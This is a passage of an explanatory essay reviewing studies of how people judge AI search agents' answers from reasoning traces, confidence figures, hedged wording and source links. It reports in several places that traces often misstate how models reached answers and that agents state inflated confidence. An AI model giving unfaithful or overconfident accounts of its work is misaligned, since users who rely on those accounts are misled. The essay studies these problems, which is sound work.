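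In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice, in almost the same words, that it might have made a mistake. The first time did not change its chance of reaching its final answer, but the second time it found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. When the researchers asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text, the more capable ones beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score. People may find this no easier, since participants in the study by Lim and colleagues agreed only modestly on which step led most directly to an answer (0.11 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement).

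Some traces also look like a search for an answer that the model was already likely to give. Du and colleagues tested small models on mathematics problems. In 61% of the smallest model's responses with reasoning mode on, the model had a better than even chance, from the first step, of eventually reaching the right answer. The percentage may be quite different for a commercial search agent.

Faithfulness varies a lot between models and tasks. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), fewer than 18% of the displayed steps were necessary to the answers of general-purpose models. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason using reinforcement learning, the figure was between 74% and 88% on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. Du and colleagues cite other work suggesting that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs the reasoning to succeed, so a trace that works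 out a hard sum probably deserves more trust than one that explains why the agent preferred one website to another. Users can't easily tell how faithful a particular trace is.

### When the user knows something the agent doesn't

Even a faithful trace can only cover information the agent has. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested what happens when the user has information the agent lacks.

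Their 752 participants acted as hiring managers. They studied ten past decisions, then judged 40 candidates, deciding first on their own and again after seeing an AI's recommendation. Each correct decision earned them 7.5 cents. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had only scores for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a score for personality fit, which carried the most weight in the formula that determined the right answers. The AI never had this score, and the researchers told participants so. The researchers designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the extra score and less accurate than people with it.

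One group saw only a spinner and the words "AI is thinking" before each recommendation. A second group saw a paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw three alternative lines of reasoning that led to the same recommendation.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI when participants had the extra score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
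| Gain in accuracy from the extra score, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

In the first half, following the AI was sensible, and the groups that saw reasoning followed it slightly more often, which made them modestly more accurate. In the second half, all three groups had good reason to go against the AI and did so more often than before, but the groups that saw reasoning did so less than the group that didn't. Longer arguments were no more persuasive than short ones.

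Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning made participants rely less on what they knew. The agreement rates support this better than the accuracy gains do. Each gain is a group's accuracy in the second half minus its accuracy in the first, so a smaller gain can mean that people did worse in the second half or better in the first. Since reasoning improved accuracy in the first half, it must have lowered accuracy in the second by less than the 3.2-point difference between the gains of 18.2 and 15.0. The effect on agreement was also fairly small, at about four percentage points.

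The researchers thought the raw reasoning traces were too long, so participants read versions that a model had rewritten. The prompt for the extensive version asked for three reasons supporting the final decision, in the style of someone still thinking it through. The prompt for the brief version ruled out endings such as "difficult to decide". Chen and colleagues themselves observe that real traces contain self-checks and signs of uncertainty, and these instructions would have removed many of them. Participants therefore saw something closer to a one-sided explanation written to resemble a trace.

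In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to visualise reasoning traces, some participants said they felt more doubt after seeing a model repeatedly check itself. Most of the others said that understanding the trace made them more confident.

The passenger could easily be in the position of these hiring managers. Suppose she heard the crew blame the delay on a missing pilot, but the agent has found only a notice in which the airline blames the weather. She could give up a valid claim after reading a fluent argument based on that notice. Unlike the participants, she can tell the agent what she heard, if she realises it doesn't have that information.

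### Arguments for and against an answer

In their exam experiment, Palod and colleagues compared plain answers, one-sided explanations, explanations that argued both for and against the answer, raw traces from DeepSeek R1, and short summaries of those traces. They conclude that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers, whether or not the answers are right.

Their tables support this for one-sided explanations, but hardly at all for traces. The paper gives percentages, from which one can work back to the number of judgments behind them:

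| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 56 of 92 (61%) | 49 of 92 (53%) | 53.8% |
| Raw trace | 73 of 96 (76%) | 53 of 96 (55%) | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 62 of 96 (65%) | 50 of 96 (52%) | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 72 of 96 (75%) | 56 of 96 (58%) | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 65 of 96 (68%) | 45 of 96 (47%) | 60.4% |

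Showing users the agent's reasoning trace raised their acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by 2. In another of the paper's tables, which pools slightly different judgments, acceptance of wrong answers was almost the same without the trace (54.2%) and with it (54.0%). The paper also states that traces significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation, but in its own figures false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, fell from 47.3% to 41.9%.

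People were best at rejecting wrong answers when they saw two-sided explanations. Palod and colleagues write that only these explanations led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones than when they saw the plain answer, but summaries also did this to a lesser extent.

Each group had only 25 people, so none of these results is firm. If every judgment were independent, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between 61% and 76%, but it could easily produce one like that between 53% and 47%. Each person made several judgments, so the judgments aren't fully independent, which weakens both comparisons. The idea behind two-sided explanations is plausible, but the measured effect is small and uncertain.

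The content of the argument against an answer also matters. In the paper's example, the AI had correctly solved an integral, and the argument against its answer listed mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without identifying an actual one. Such lists don't seem to have made people more suspicious of everything, since those who saw both sides accepted more right answers than those who saw only the answer. A search agent's argument against an answer could be more specific. For example, "The claim fails if the weather caused the delay" gives the passenger a fact to check.

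After each question, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the raw traces and 83.0% of the one-sided explanations. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations after R1 had answered, so they could not directly show how R1 reached its answer. A designer who asks users which display best explains the agent may choose the least faithful one.

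A trace that made no sense to people seems to have been a useful warning. Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful, but only 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. Their judgments were correct more often when they found the trace unhelpful (66.7%) than when they found it helpful (55.8%).

The experiment was small, and it leaves open whether the result holds for easier material. Palod and colleagues cite *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), which used general-knowledge questions and found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. The experiment also doesn't show whether explanations save enough time to be worth their risks. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that explanations from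 a language model helped people judge answers more efficiently without making them less accurate overall, but people also accepted more of the AI's answers and missed errors as a result.

### Long traces and short summaries

Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 people ten logic questions modelled on the American law-school entrance test, and a chatbot to help answer them. One group saw only the chatbot's answer, another also saw a short summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning first and had to click a button to see the answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI would get exactly half right, and they predicted that seeing either the summary or the full reasoning would improve people's scores.

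Seeing summaries of the agent's reasoning did not help people answer more questions correctly. They got 6.11 right on average, compared with 6.18 for people who saw only answers. But the summaries raised average trust from 3.61 to 3.83 out of 5. Both groups used GPT-5, so the comparison is fair. It suggests that a summary can make an agent seem more trustworthy without helping people use it better.

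The group that saw full traces got only 5.46 questions right on average, but trusted the chatbot about as much as the summary group did. All three groups believed they had got about eight right, so the full-trace group overestimated its score the most.

The length of the traces may not have caused the lower scores. GPT-5's full trace isn't available, so the researchers used a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, for this group. The two models did equally well on the ten questions, but participants could also ask the chatbot other questions, and the smaller model may have been worse at answering those. Hiding the answer behind a button could also have affected the scores.

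Comments from participants who saw the full traces show that about 35% mostly took their answers from the chatbot, while 21% worked out their own answer and compared it with the chatbot's reasoning. Another 10% found the traces a burden. One described the responses as "so incredibly long", and another asked the chatbot to "dumb it down", which in effect replaces the full trace with a summary.

How a product shows its reasoning may matter less than how good the reasoning is. In *Seeing the reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied people checking facts with an AI's help and found that the format of the reasoning had no significant effect. Participants were more sensitive to how reliable the reasoning was. They wanted it presented in steps, with some indication of how certain each step was.

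### Errors that readers miss

To benefit from a trace, people have to notice any errors in it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people whether an AI's reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Each person saw a picture and a description of a social situation, along with the AI's reasoning about whether the behaviour in it was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail.

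People reported an error in 69.0% of the cases with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the cases with sound reasoning, so some of their correct reports were probably guesses. People who missed an error rated their trust in the AI at 3.12 out of 7, almost as high as the 3.23 from people who had read sound reasoning. People who noticed an error rated their trust at 1.99.

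Missing steps were also the most common flaw when the researchers examined reasoning from six AI models, affecting roughly 56% to 68% of it. The models were also poor at detecting these gaps. When a prompt asked specifically about missing steps, they detected them 90% of the time but also reported errors in half of the sound reasoning, so a company can't easily solve the problem by having a second AI review the trace.

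A trace that never mentioned the passenger's second flight would be dangerous because every line could still be true, and she would notice the omission only if she remembered the flight herself. However, some of the omissions in the experiment may have been steps that people thought were too obvious to state.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning. When it used words such as "definitely" and "obvious", people reported errors 40.5% of the time, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for cautious wording. Average trust was 2.70 for both confident and neutral wording. The rates of reported errors are too low to cover only flawed reasoning and seem to include sound reasoning too, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. The researchers report that the effect was largest for missing steps, where a fall in detection would do the most harm.

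Moral judgments often have no agreed right answer, and people who shared the AI's verdict may have been less inclined to look for faults. But the researchers asked everyone directly about errors, and the passenger would probably notice fewer without being asked.

Lim and colleagues compared six formats for presenting reasoning, using problems with definite answers. They recruited 50 participants in university classes. The participants looked for errors in all six versions of the same problem, some of which contained a planted mistake. In the plainest format that showed reasoning, the model worked through the problem step by step. In another, it wrote a plan and then carried it out.

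The plan was the most popular format overall, but people were worse at judging whether it contained errors than they were with the plain steps. They located 57.1% of the planted errors in the plan, compared with 95.5% in the plain steps, and they reported errors in 19.2% of the correct plans, compared with 7.7% of the correct plain steps. Participants most often named a third format, which split the problem into smaller questions, as the best for locating errors. They located 90.5% of the errors in it, but they also reported errors in 20.8% of its correct versions, the highest rate of any format.

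Some of these differences amount to only a few people. Thirteen participants preferred the plan and 11 the plain steps. The false-alarm rates probably correspond to five and two people out of 26. The gap in locating errors is much larger and harder to attribute to chance. Lim and colleagues suggest that a format's structure can hide errors or direct attention to the wrong place. A neat plan may be a good way to show the passenger what her agent intends to do, but she still needs to see the steps to check what it did.

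### When a trace helps

A trace helps people judge an answer when they can compare its steps with something they know or can look up. Suppose the passenger's agent reports that it chose the Tuesday morning flight, took the minimum delay from the regulator's page, and gave little weight to the airline's account of the cause. She can check the flight from memory and the minimum delay by opening the page. She can't judge whether the airline's account deserved so little weight without seeing the evidence on both sides. Showing her the flight on its own line would probably help her more than showing her the whole trace.

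The trace can help a user catch a mistake even if it doesn't faithfully show how the agent reasoned. If the agent is about to file a claim for the wrong flight, the passenger can see that from the line that names the flight. Faithfulness matters more for questions she can't answer by checking the result, such as whether her own guess or an advertisement influenced the agent, or whether it would make the same choice next time.

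The ability to check steps may explain some of the differences between the experiments. Lim and colleagues' problems took about four steps, and participants had what they needed on the screen. These participants found nearly all the errors in the plain text. In the exam experiment, people who thought they might be able to solve a problem with more time judged 61.7% of the answers correctly with a trace and 47.4% without one. Those who said they already knew the answer did better without a trace (80.0% against 63.6%), but there were so few of them that the difference may mean little. The hiring managers, by contrast, got no feedback on their decisions, and the reasons they read all supported the same conclusion.

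Users can't catch every error by checking an agent's logic. Research from the MIT Media Lab suggests that people can better recognise a deceptive AI explanation if they notice that its statements don't follow from one another. But if an agent reasons correctly from information about the wrong flight, its trace will contain no logical error.

Long agent runs are harder to check because later steps build on earlier ones. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found that errors in research agents often emerge when the agent repeatedly reuses a weakly supported claim as evidence. The claim will then seem well established to someone who reads only the last few steps. The paper also found that even automated auditors had difficulty locating the first error in a run.

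People may still feel reassured. Users of *InterDeepResearch* (2026), a research agent that displays how information flows through its work, said that this display increased their confidence and made the results feel credible. One user was confident that the final report was truthful because their trust had grown while working with the agent. That confidence may have been justified, but the summaries in the logic experiment also produced a feeling of credibility without improving people's answers.

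*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes a reasoning format designed for users to check. Each step states its goal, its assumptions and an intermediate result. A user who spots a mistake can correct that step, and the model continues from there, keeping the earlier steps. The passenger could change the flight without restarting her request.

Fernandes and colleagues suggest that products instead ask users for their own reasoning before showing the model's. This may help, but the hiring managers always made their own decision first, and reading the AI's reasoning still moved them towards its recommendation. They also couldn't give the AI the score it was missing. If an agent asked the passenger what she had heard about the delay, it could use her answer in its work, and she wouldn't have to defend what she had heard against a persuasive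 argument afterwards.

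## What happens when users see the agent's confidence

A confidence figure is quicker to read than a reasoning trace, which may also leave out the step that matters. If the passenger's agent wrote "80% confident" beside its answer about compensation, she could use that figure to decide how carefully to check the answer. But this works only if the figure is accurate and she knows what it means, and neither is guaranteed.

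### Where a confidence figure comes from

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three main ways for developers to get a confidence figure. They can use the probabilities the model computes as it writes, ask the model how sure it is, or give it the same question several times and check how far its answers agree.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each token it might write next. Villavicencio and colleagues turned these probabilities into an uncertainty score for each word:

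uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability of the word's tokens)

Suppose a word has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Its uncertainty score is 29%, although the model had only a 36% chance of writing the whole word (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5). Averaging stops long words from looking doubtful just because they have more tokens, but the resulting score isn't the chance that the word is wrong. Token probabilities also measure how likely the wording is, not whether it is true. A model may split its probability between "€400" and "400 euros", which mean the same thing, or give a high probability to a false figure that appeared often in its training data.

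When a model states its confidence, the figure is simply more text that it has generated. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) obtained this figure by sending a separate request after each answer for a whole number from 0 to 100. A percentage can be less trustworthy than a phrase, even though it looks more exact. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, but in 80% when it had to give a number.

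Measuring how often an agent repeats the same answer gives a confidence figure without asking the model to judge itself. If the agent answers the passenger's question ten times and picks the morning flight eight times, the figure is 80%. This takes about ten times as much computing, and the figure can still be high for a wrong answer if every run relies on the same misleading page.

An agent can write "You are entitled to €400" in a firm tone without any part of the system having worked out how likely that is. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) cites earlier work that attributes firm wording partly to training, because the people who rate models' answers prefer the ones that sound certain.

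### What calibration does and doesn't promise

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Suppose the passenger and 99 other travellers each get an answer at a calibrated 80%. Twenty of those answers are wrong, and she can't tell from the confidence figure whether hers is one of them. She can still use the figure to decide how much time to spend on checking.

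A confidence figure can be calibrated and still be useless. An agent that is right 80% of the time and writes "80%" beside every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't tell which answers to check first. Real agents often have the opposite problem. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was consistently higher than their success rate, but still helped to rank cases from more to less doubtful. A product could use such figures to decide which answers to flag, without displaying the numbers.

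An agent can be much less reliable over a long search than at any single step. If it takes ten independent steps and each is 95% reliable, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%. To reach 95% for the whole search, each step would have to be about 99.5% reliable. The 60% is only an illustration, because real steps aren't independent (one bad page can spoil several of them) and an agent may notice a mistake and go back. Still, a user who sees "95% confident" beside every step shouldn't assume that the final claim has a 95% chance of being valid.

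Search agents do worse in measurements than this arithmetic suggests. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents reported their confidence with each action. Halfway through a search, their confidence averaged 77%, but only 31% of the searches succeeded. By the end it had fallen to 65%, still more than twice the success rate. Web search may be part of the cause. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that agents became more overconfident when they could search the web and less overconfident when they could run code. The paper suggests that code returns a definite result, while web pages provide noisy evidence that an agent can mistake for confirmation.

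Models also differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 or more out of 100. Its confidence in these answers averaged about 98, but only about 82% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. A user who switches products may therefore have to relearn how often a "95%" answer is right.

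### Confident wording

Most answers don't include a confidence score, so people judge confidence from the wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The rates for "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" differed by 16 points, although the two phrases mean nearly the same thing.

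Rathi and colleagues studied whether firm wording justifies this response, both in English and in other languages. They prompted three models to answer about 7,500 multiple-choice exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and to include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. They also recruited 45 bilingual people for each language except Mandarin. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the beginning of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves.

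The table shows the results for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three models. The second column is calculated from GPT-4o's overall accuracy in the paper.

| Language | All answers wrong | Strongly worded answers wrong | People relied on strong wording | Wrong and relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19% | 11% | 66% | 7% |
| French | 24% | 16% | 55% | 9% |
| German | 22% | 15% | 62% | 10% |
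| Japanese | 23% | 15% | 79% | 12% |

GPT-4o's tone was some guide to its accuracy, since its strongly worded answers were wrong less often than its answers overall. Much of the difference between English and the other languages also reflects the model's lower accuracy in those languages. But Llama-3.1-70B, a model anyone can download, was wrong in 36% of its strongly worded English answers and about 33% of all its English answers, so strong wording was not a sign that an answer was more likely to be right.

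The last column multiplies the two before it to estimate how often someone would rely on a strongly worded answer that is wrong. The estimate is rough because the error rates and the reliance rates come from different questions, and because the participants never saw a full answer, which they might have found implausible.

Translating a cautious phrase doesn't always preserve its effect on users. GPT-4o hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers, far more often than in English, in line with how people write Japanese. But bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English, perhaps because they expected hedging anyway. An agent can also persuade people without words like "definitely". Models seldom express certainty or doubt unless a prompt asks for it, and Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones.

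*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether adding doubt to an AI's answers helps users, in a preregistered experiment with 404 people. According to a summary of the paper, people who saw expressions of uncertainty, particularly in the first person, relied less on wrong answers and answered medical questions more accurately. Villavicencio and colleagues add that "I'm not sure, but..." worked better than an impersonal statement of uncertainty.

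In a less encouraging study, described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging led people to accept fewer recommendations but did not improve their accuracy. This need not conflict with the other results, because hedges help people tell good answers from bad ones only if they appear mostly on the bad ones. An agent that hedges every answer only makes users more doubtful of all of them.

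### Highlighting a doubtful number

The best evidence that a confidence display can improve decisions comes from research on people choosing delivery vehicles. In the experiment described earlier, about half of the people using the AI tool chose wrongly when it made a mistake. AI tool users still rated the experience 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1 among people using web search. Spatharioti and colleagues also found that both groups rated the results about equally reliable, so those the tool misled seem not to have noticed.

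The researchers then gave 120 new participants an AI tool and three pairs of vehicles to compare. The tool, built on GPT-3, usually got the third pair wrong on the first query. One group saw plain text. A second group saw a red highlight on any measurement the model had given a probability of 50% or less. The third group saw the same red highlights, plus green ones on all other measurements.

On the third pair, 26% of the people who saw plain text chose the right vehicle, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlights alone and 58% of those who saw both colours. All three groups did well on the easy pairs.

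People improved because they sent follow-up queries. On the third pair, 31 people with highlights began by asking the tool for the whole comparison, and 15 of them sent a meaningful follow-up. On the easy pair before it, only 5 of the 24 who began this way did. In the plain-text group, 19 people began this way on both pairs, and only two ever followed up. People with highlights therefore checked again mostly when there was something to find, as they should with a confidence display. The highlights had little effect on how reliable people thought the tool was. Average ratings were 4.1 out of 5 with plain text, 3.8 with red highlights and 4.0 with both colours, and the differences were not statistically significant.

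The experiment made the error unusually easy to correct, though. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the third pair, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figures. A search agent that has misread a page may repeat its mistake. The doubtful item was also a single number, which took only one more query to check. Even so, more than 40% of the people who saw highlights chose the wrong vehicle.

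Developers may also find the method hard to copy. Spatharioti and colleagues had to switch from GPT-3.5 to the older GPT-3 because OpenAI didn't provide token probabilities for the newer model. They also warn that these probabilities may not match accuracy, and that training on people's preferences can worsen the match.

### Marks on words, reasoning steps and whole answers

A search agent's answer contains many claims, some more doubtful than others. Villavicencio and colleagues tested how finely a confidence display should distinguish between them. They recruited 192 people who had degrees but didn't work in medicine, and gave them eight hard medical questions with pre-generated answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search Google before deciding whether to accept it.

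A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. Another quarter saw each word shaded in red according to its token probability. A third group saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty. The last group saw a single bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. The diagram and the bar used the model's self-reported uncertainty.

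| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final answers correct | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |

Marking doubtful words made people agree with the AI more often. Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so the marking didn't help people tell them apart. The paper doesn't establish why this happened. People may have taken the many unmarked words as confirmed, and a single shaded word in a medical answer doesn't show them what to look up.

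The diagram of reasoning steps didn't change how often people agreed, but it made them check outside sources less. Participants clicked a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% without uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Yet they were also less sure of their own answers. Some may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool seemed to summarise all the key information.

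The diagram may have saved people some unnecessary searches. People who saw it searched the web 33.9% of the time when the answer was wrong and only 15.7% of the time when it was right. The group without uncertainty information searched 34.2% of the time overall, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers. It is less clear whether the diagram also saved unnecessary link clicks, because the paper's figures for those clicks are inconsistent.

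None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, the time people took or their confidence in the AI's answers. The displays differed in format as well as in how finely they divided an answer. One was shaded text, one an interactive diagram and one a bar, and the shading used a different source of uncertainty from the other two. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as realistic, since developers would use different methods at each level. But these differences mean that a better diagram, or better figures in the same diagram, might have produced a different result.

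### Probabilities compared with explanations

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared showing people an AI's confidence with showing them its explanation. In the study, 100 science and engineering students worked on ten visual puzzles, each a grid of patterns with one missing. The AI suggested the right answer on six puzzles and a wrong one on four. One group saw the suggestion with a written explanation, and another saw it with the probability the model gave to each possible answer. The other three groups got no AI help, the suggestion alone, or the suggestion with a heatmap.

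When the AI was wrong, students who saw explanations found the right answer in 13 of 80 decisions (16.2%), and those who saw probabilities did so in 30 of 80 (37.5%). Each group had 20 students. A student who rejected the AI's answer but then chose another wrong one counted as a failure. Students working alone solved only about a quarter of the puzzles, so some may have spotted the AI's error and been unable to correct it.

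The paper's original version from April 2026 reported a highly significant difference in error recovery across conditions and concluded that explanations substantially suppress recovery. However, it gave the same test statistic for error recovery as for overall accuracy, which suggests that one was copied by mistake. An August revision, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found the differences in recovery were not significant (p = .055) and withdrew the original claim, so the gap between 16.2% and 37.5% is not an established effect. The gap is still large enough to justify a bigger experiment, because a p-value just above the usual threshold of .05 doesn't show that the displays work equally well.

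Students who saw probabilities also accepted fewer of the AI's correct suggestions, 75.8% compared with 84.2%. Overall, they solved 60.5% of the puzzles, while those who saw explanations solved 57.0%. The AI alone would have solved 60%.

With verbal logic questions the order was reversed. Among 80 other students, those who saw explanations got 72.5% right, and those who saw probabilities got 47.0%. The explanation group also recovered from more of the AI's errors (47.5% compared with 35.0%). The model had often given very high probabilities to wrong answers, which misled students. This is a good reason not to replace explanations with percentages everywhere, but explanations aren't dependable either. In another experiment with similar questions, summaries of a model's reasoning raised trust but not scores.

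Cohen and colleagues also calculated what share of the visual puzzles would have been solved if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its probability was much higher than the runner-up's, and used the student's answer otherwise. The result was 69.5%, more than the AI or any group of students achieved. They reused answers from the probability group, so the policy still needs to be tested on new people. But a confidence figure may be more useful for deciding which questions need a person's attention than for showing to users.

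### What people take a percentage to mean

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight regular AI users, all under 30, about displays such as "85% confidence". Some understood this as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already done the checking: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

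These misunderstandings could lead to different behaviour. If the passenger thinks "85%" means most of the answer is accurate, she may look for the faulty part, but if she thinks it means the agent has verified everything, she will send the claim.

In a larger experiment, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a physics problem, the dose of a blood-pressure drug or caring for a snake plant. The answer was either right or wrong. Most participants also saw an indication of high or low confidence, which was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

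Participants rated answers shown with high confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, and those shown with low confidence 3.62. Ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, respectively. The arbitrary confidence levels thus affected ratings as much as actual correctness did, but both effects were small. Displays with percentages got the lowest trust ratings, even though most interviewees had said they preferred percentages to labels.

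Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected trust. Users of a search agent may never find out whether its answer was right, so the indicator may keep affecting their trust. Trust fell further when the chatbot had expressed high confidence in an answer that turned out to be wrong, so a company that exaggerates its agent's confidence may lose users' trust later.

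People may also become more confident in their own decisions when the AI appears certain. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Explaining the uncertainty did not affect their confidence.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested highlights on real AI-written answers from Google, using a sample of 4,927 people representative of American adults. Orange marked text in which the AI had low confidence, and green marked high confidence. Highlighting made people trust the answers less and made them less willing to share them. Trust fell less with both colours than with orange alone. The paper concludes that highlighting has these effects whether confidence is high or low, but no participants saw green alone, so the experiment can't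 show what it would do.

People who saw highlights also clicked on fewer results and spent less time evaluating them. This seems to contradict the vehicle experiment, where highlights led to more checking. The tasks may explain the difference. People choosing a vehicle needed a particular number and could ask for it again, while Li and Aral asked people how much they trusted answers about matters such as gun control and inflation. Someone with no decision to make may not bother to check a doubtful answer.

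### Changed behaviour or changed feelings

| Display | What people did | What people felt | Were decisions better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted numbers (Spatharioti and colleagues) | Asked more follow-up questions | Little change in ratings | Yes, when the AI was wrong |
| Marked words (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Agreed more with right and wrong answers | No clear change | No |
| Marked reasoning steps (same experiment) | Clicked and searched less | Less sure of their own answers | No |
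| One figure for the answer (same experiment) | No clear change in agreement | Less sure of their own answers | No |
| Probabilities for each option (Cohen and colleagues) | Perhaps caught more errors in visual puzzles | Found the display clearer in visual puzzles | No clear gain |
| Confidence labels and percentages (Warren and colleagues) | Not measured | Small changes in trust and perceived accuracy | Not measured |
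| Highlighted passages (Li and Aral) | Clicked less and spent less time | Less trust | Not measured |

Highlighting numbers was the only display that clearly changed behaviour for the better. First-person hedges may do so too, given the 2024 result, but later evidence on hedging is mixed. Marks on words and reasoning steps changed behaviour without improving decisions. A single confidence figure for a whole answer, the easiest display to build, mostly changed how people felt. Users' ratings also didn't show which display worked, because people liked the vehicle tool about as much whether or not it helped them avoid a mistake.

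The highlights that worked pointed to one item people could easily check. For the passenger, "I'm not sure which Tuesday flight you mean" would probably be more useful than "80% confident", because she can answer from memory. Knowing an answer is doubtful helps less when the user can't resolve the doubt. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an experiment in which confidence scores led people to accept high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions didn't improve, though, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

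The same review cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that a model's observed accuracy had more effect than its stated confidence on whether people accepted its answers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore suggests showing users how reliable an agent has been in tests instead of the confidence it reports. It lists as an open question whether this would lead people to trust agents more appropriately. A test result is an average, so an agent that found the right flight for 95 of 100 passengers may still have picked the wrong one for the current user.

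## Whether sources lead users to check answers

A link lets a user check the specific answer she is reading, something an average test result can't do. The link helps only if she opens the page and it supports what the agent wrote. Audits have found that cited pages often don't support the answer, and in experiments many people never opened them.

### Why links are reassuring

A search engine gives users a list of links, and they have to open one to learn much. An AI answer gives the conclusion first and the link after it. People used to search engines may assume that the system found the statement on the linked page, although some models add sources only after writing the answer. However, most of the regular chat-search users interviewed in the earlier study didn't take links as a sign that the system had searched at all.

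Links can reassure even people who never open them. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026), 57 people stepped through a scripted chat about coffee and heart health. One participant was "satisfied since it also pasted source links" but hadn't double-checked the answer. Another said they had never used the links in a chat because the point of a chatbot was "to get information in one place".

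This reaction makes some sense. People who cite a source risk embarrassment if a reader looks it up, so their citations are a sign of care. A language model doesn't face that risk, so its citations aren't the same sign of care.

Answers can also sound well sourced without any link. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used software to examine 368,644 exchanges in which a chatbot made a checkable claim and the user replied. It found appeals to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers, but a web address in only 1.33%. In a small check by hand, only two-thirds of the appeals to authority were genuine, which would lower the first figure to about 21%. The second figure is probably too low because the saved records seem to have lost many links. They show web addresses in just 0.5% of answers from Perplexity, a search tool that normally lists its sources.

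### Three ways a citation fails

A citation can fail because the page doesn't exist, the page doesn't support the claim, or the agent left out pages that contradict the claim.

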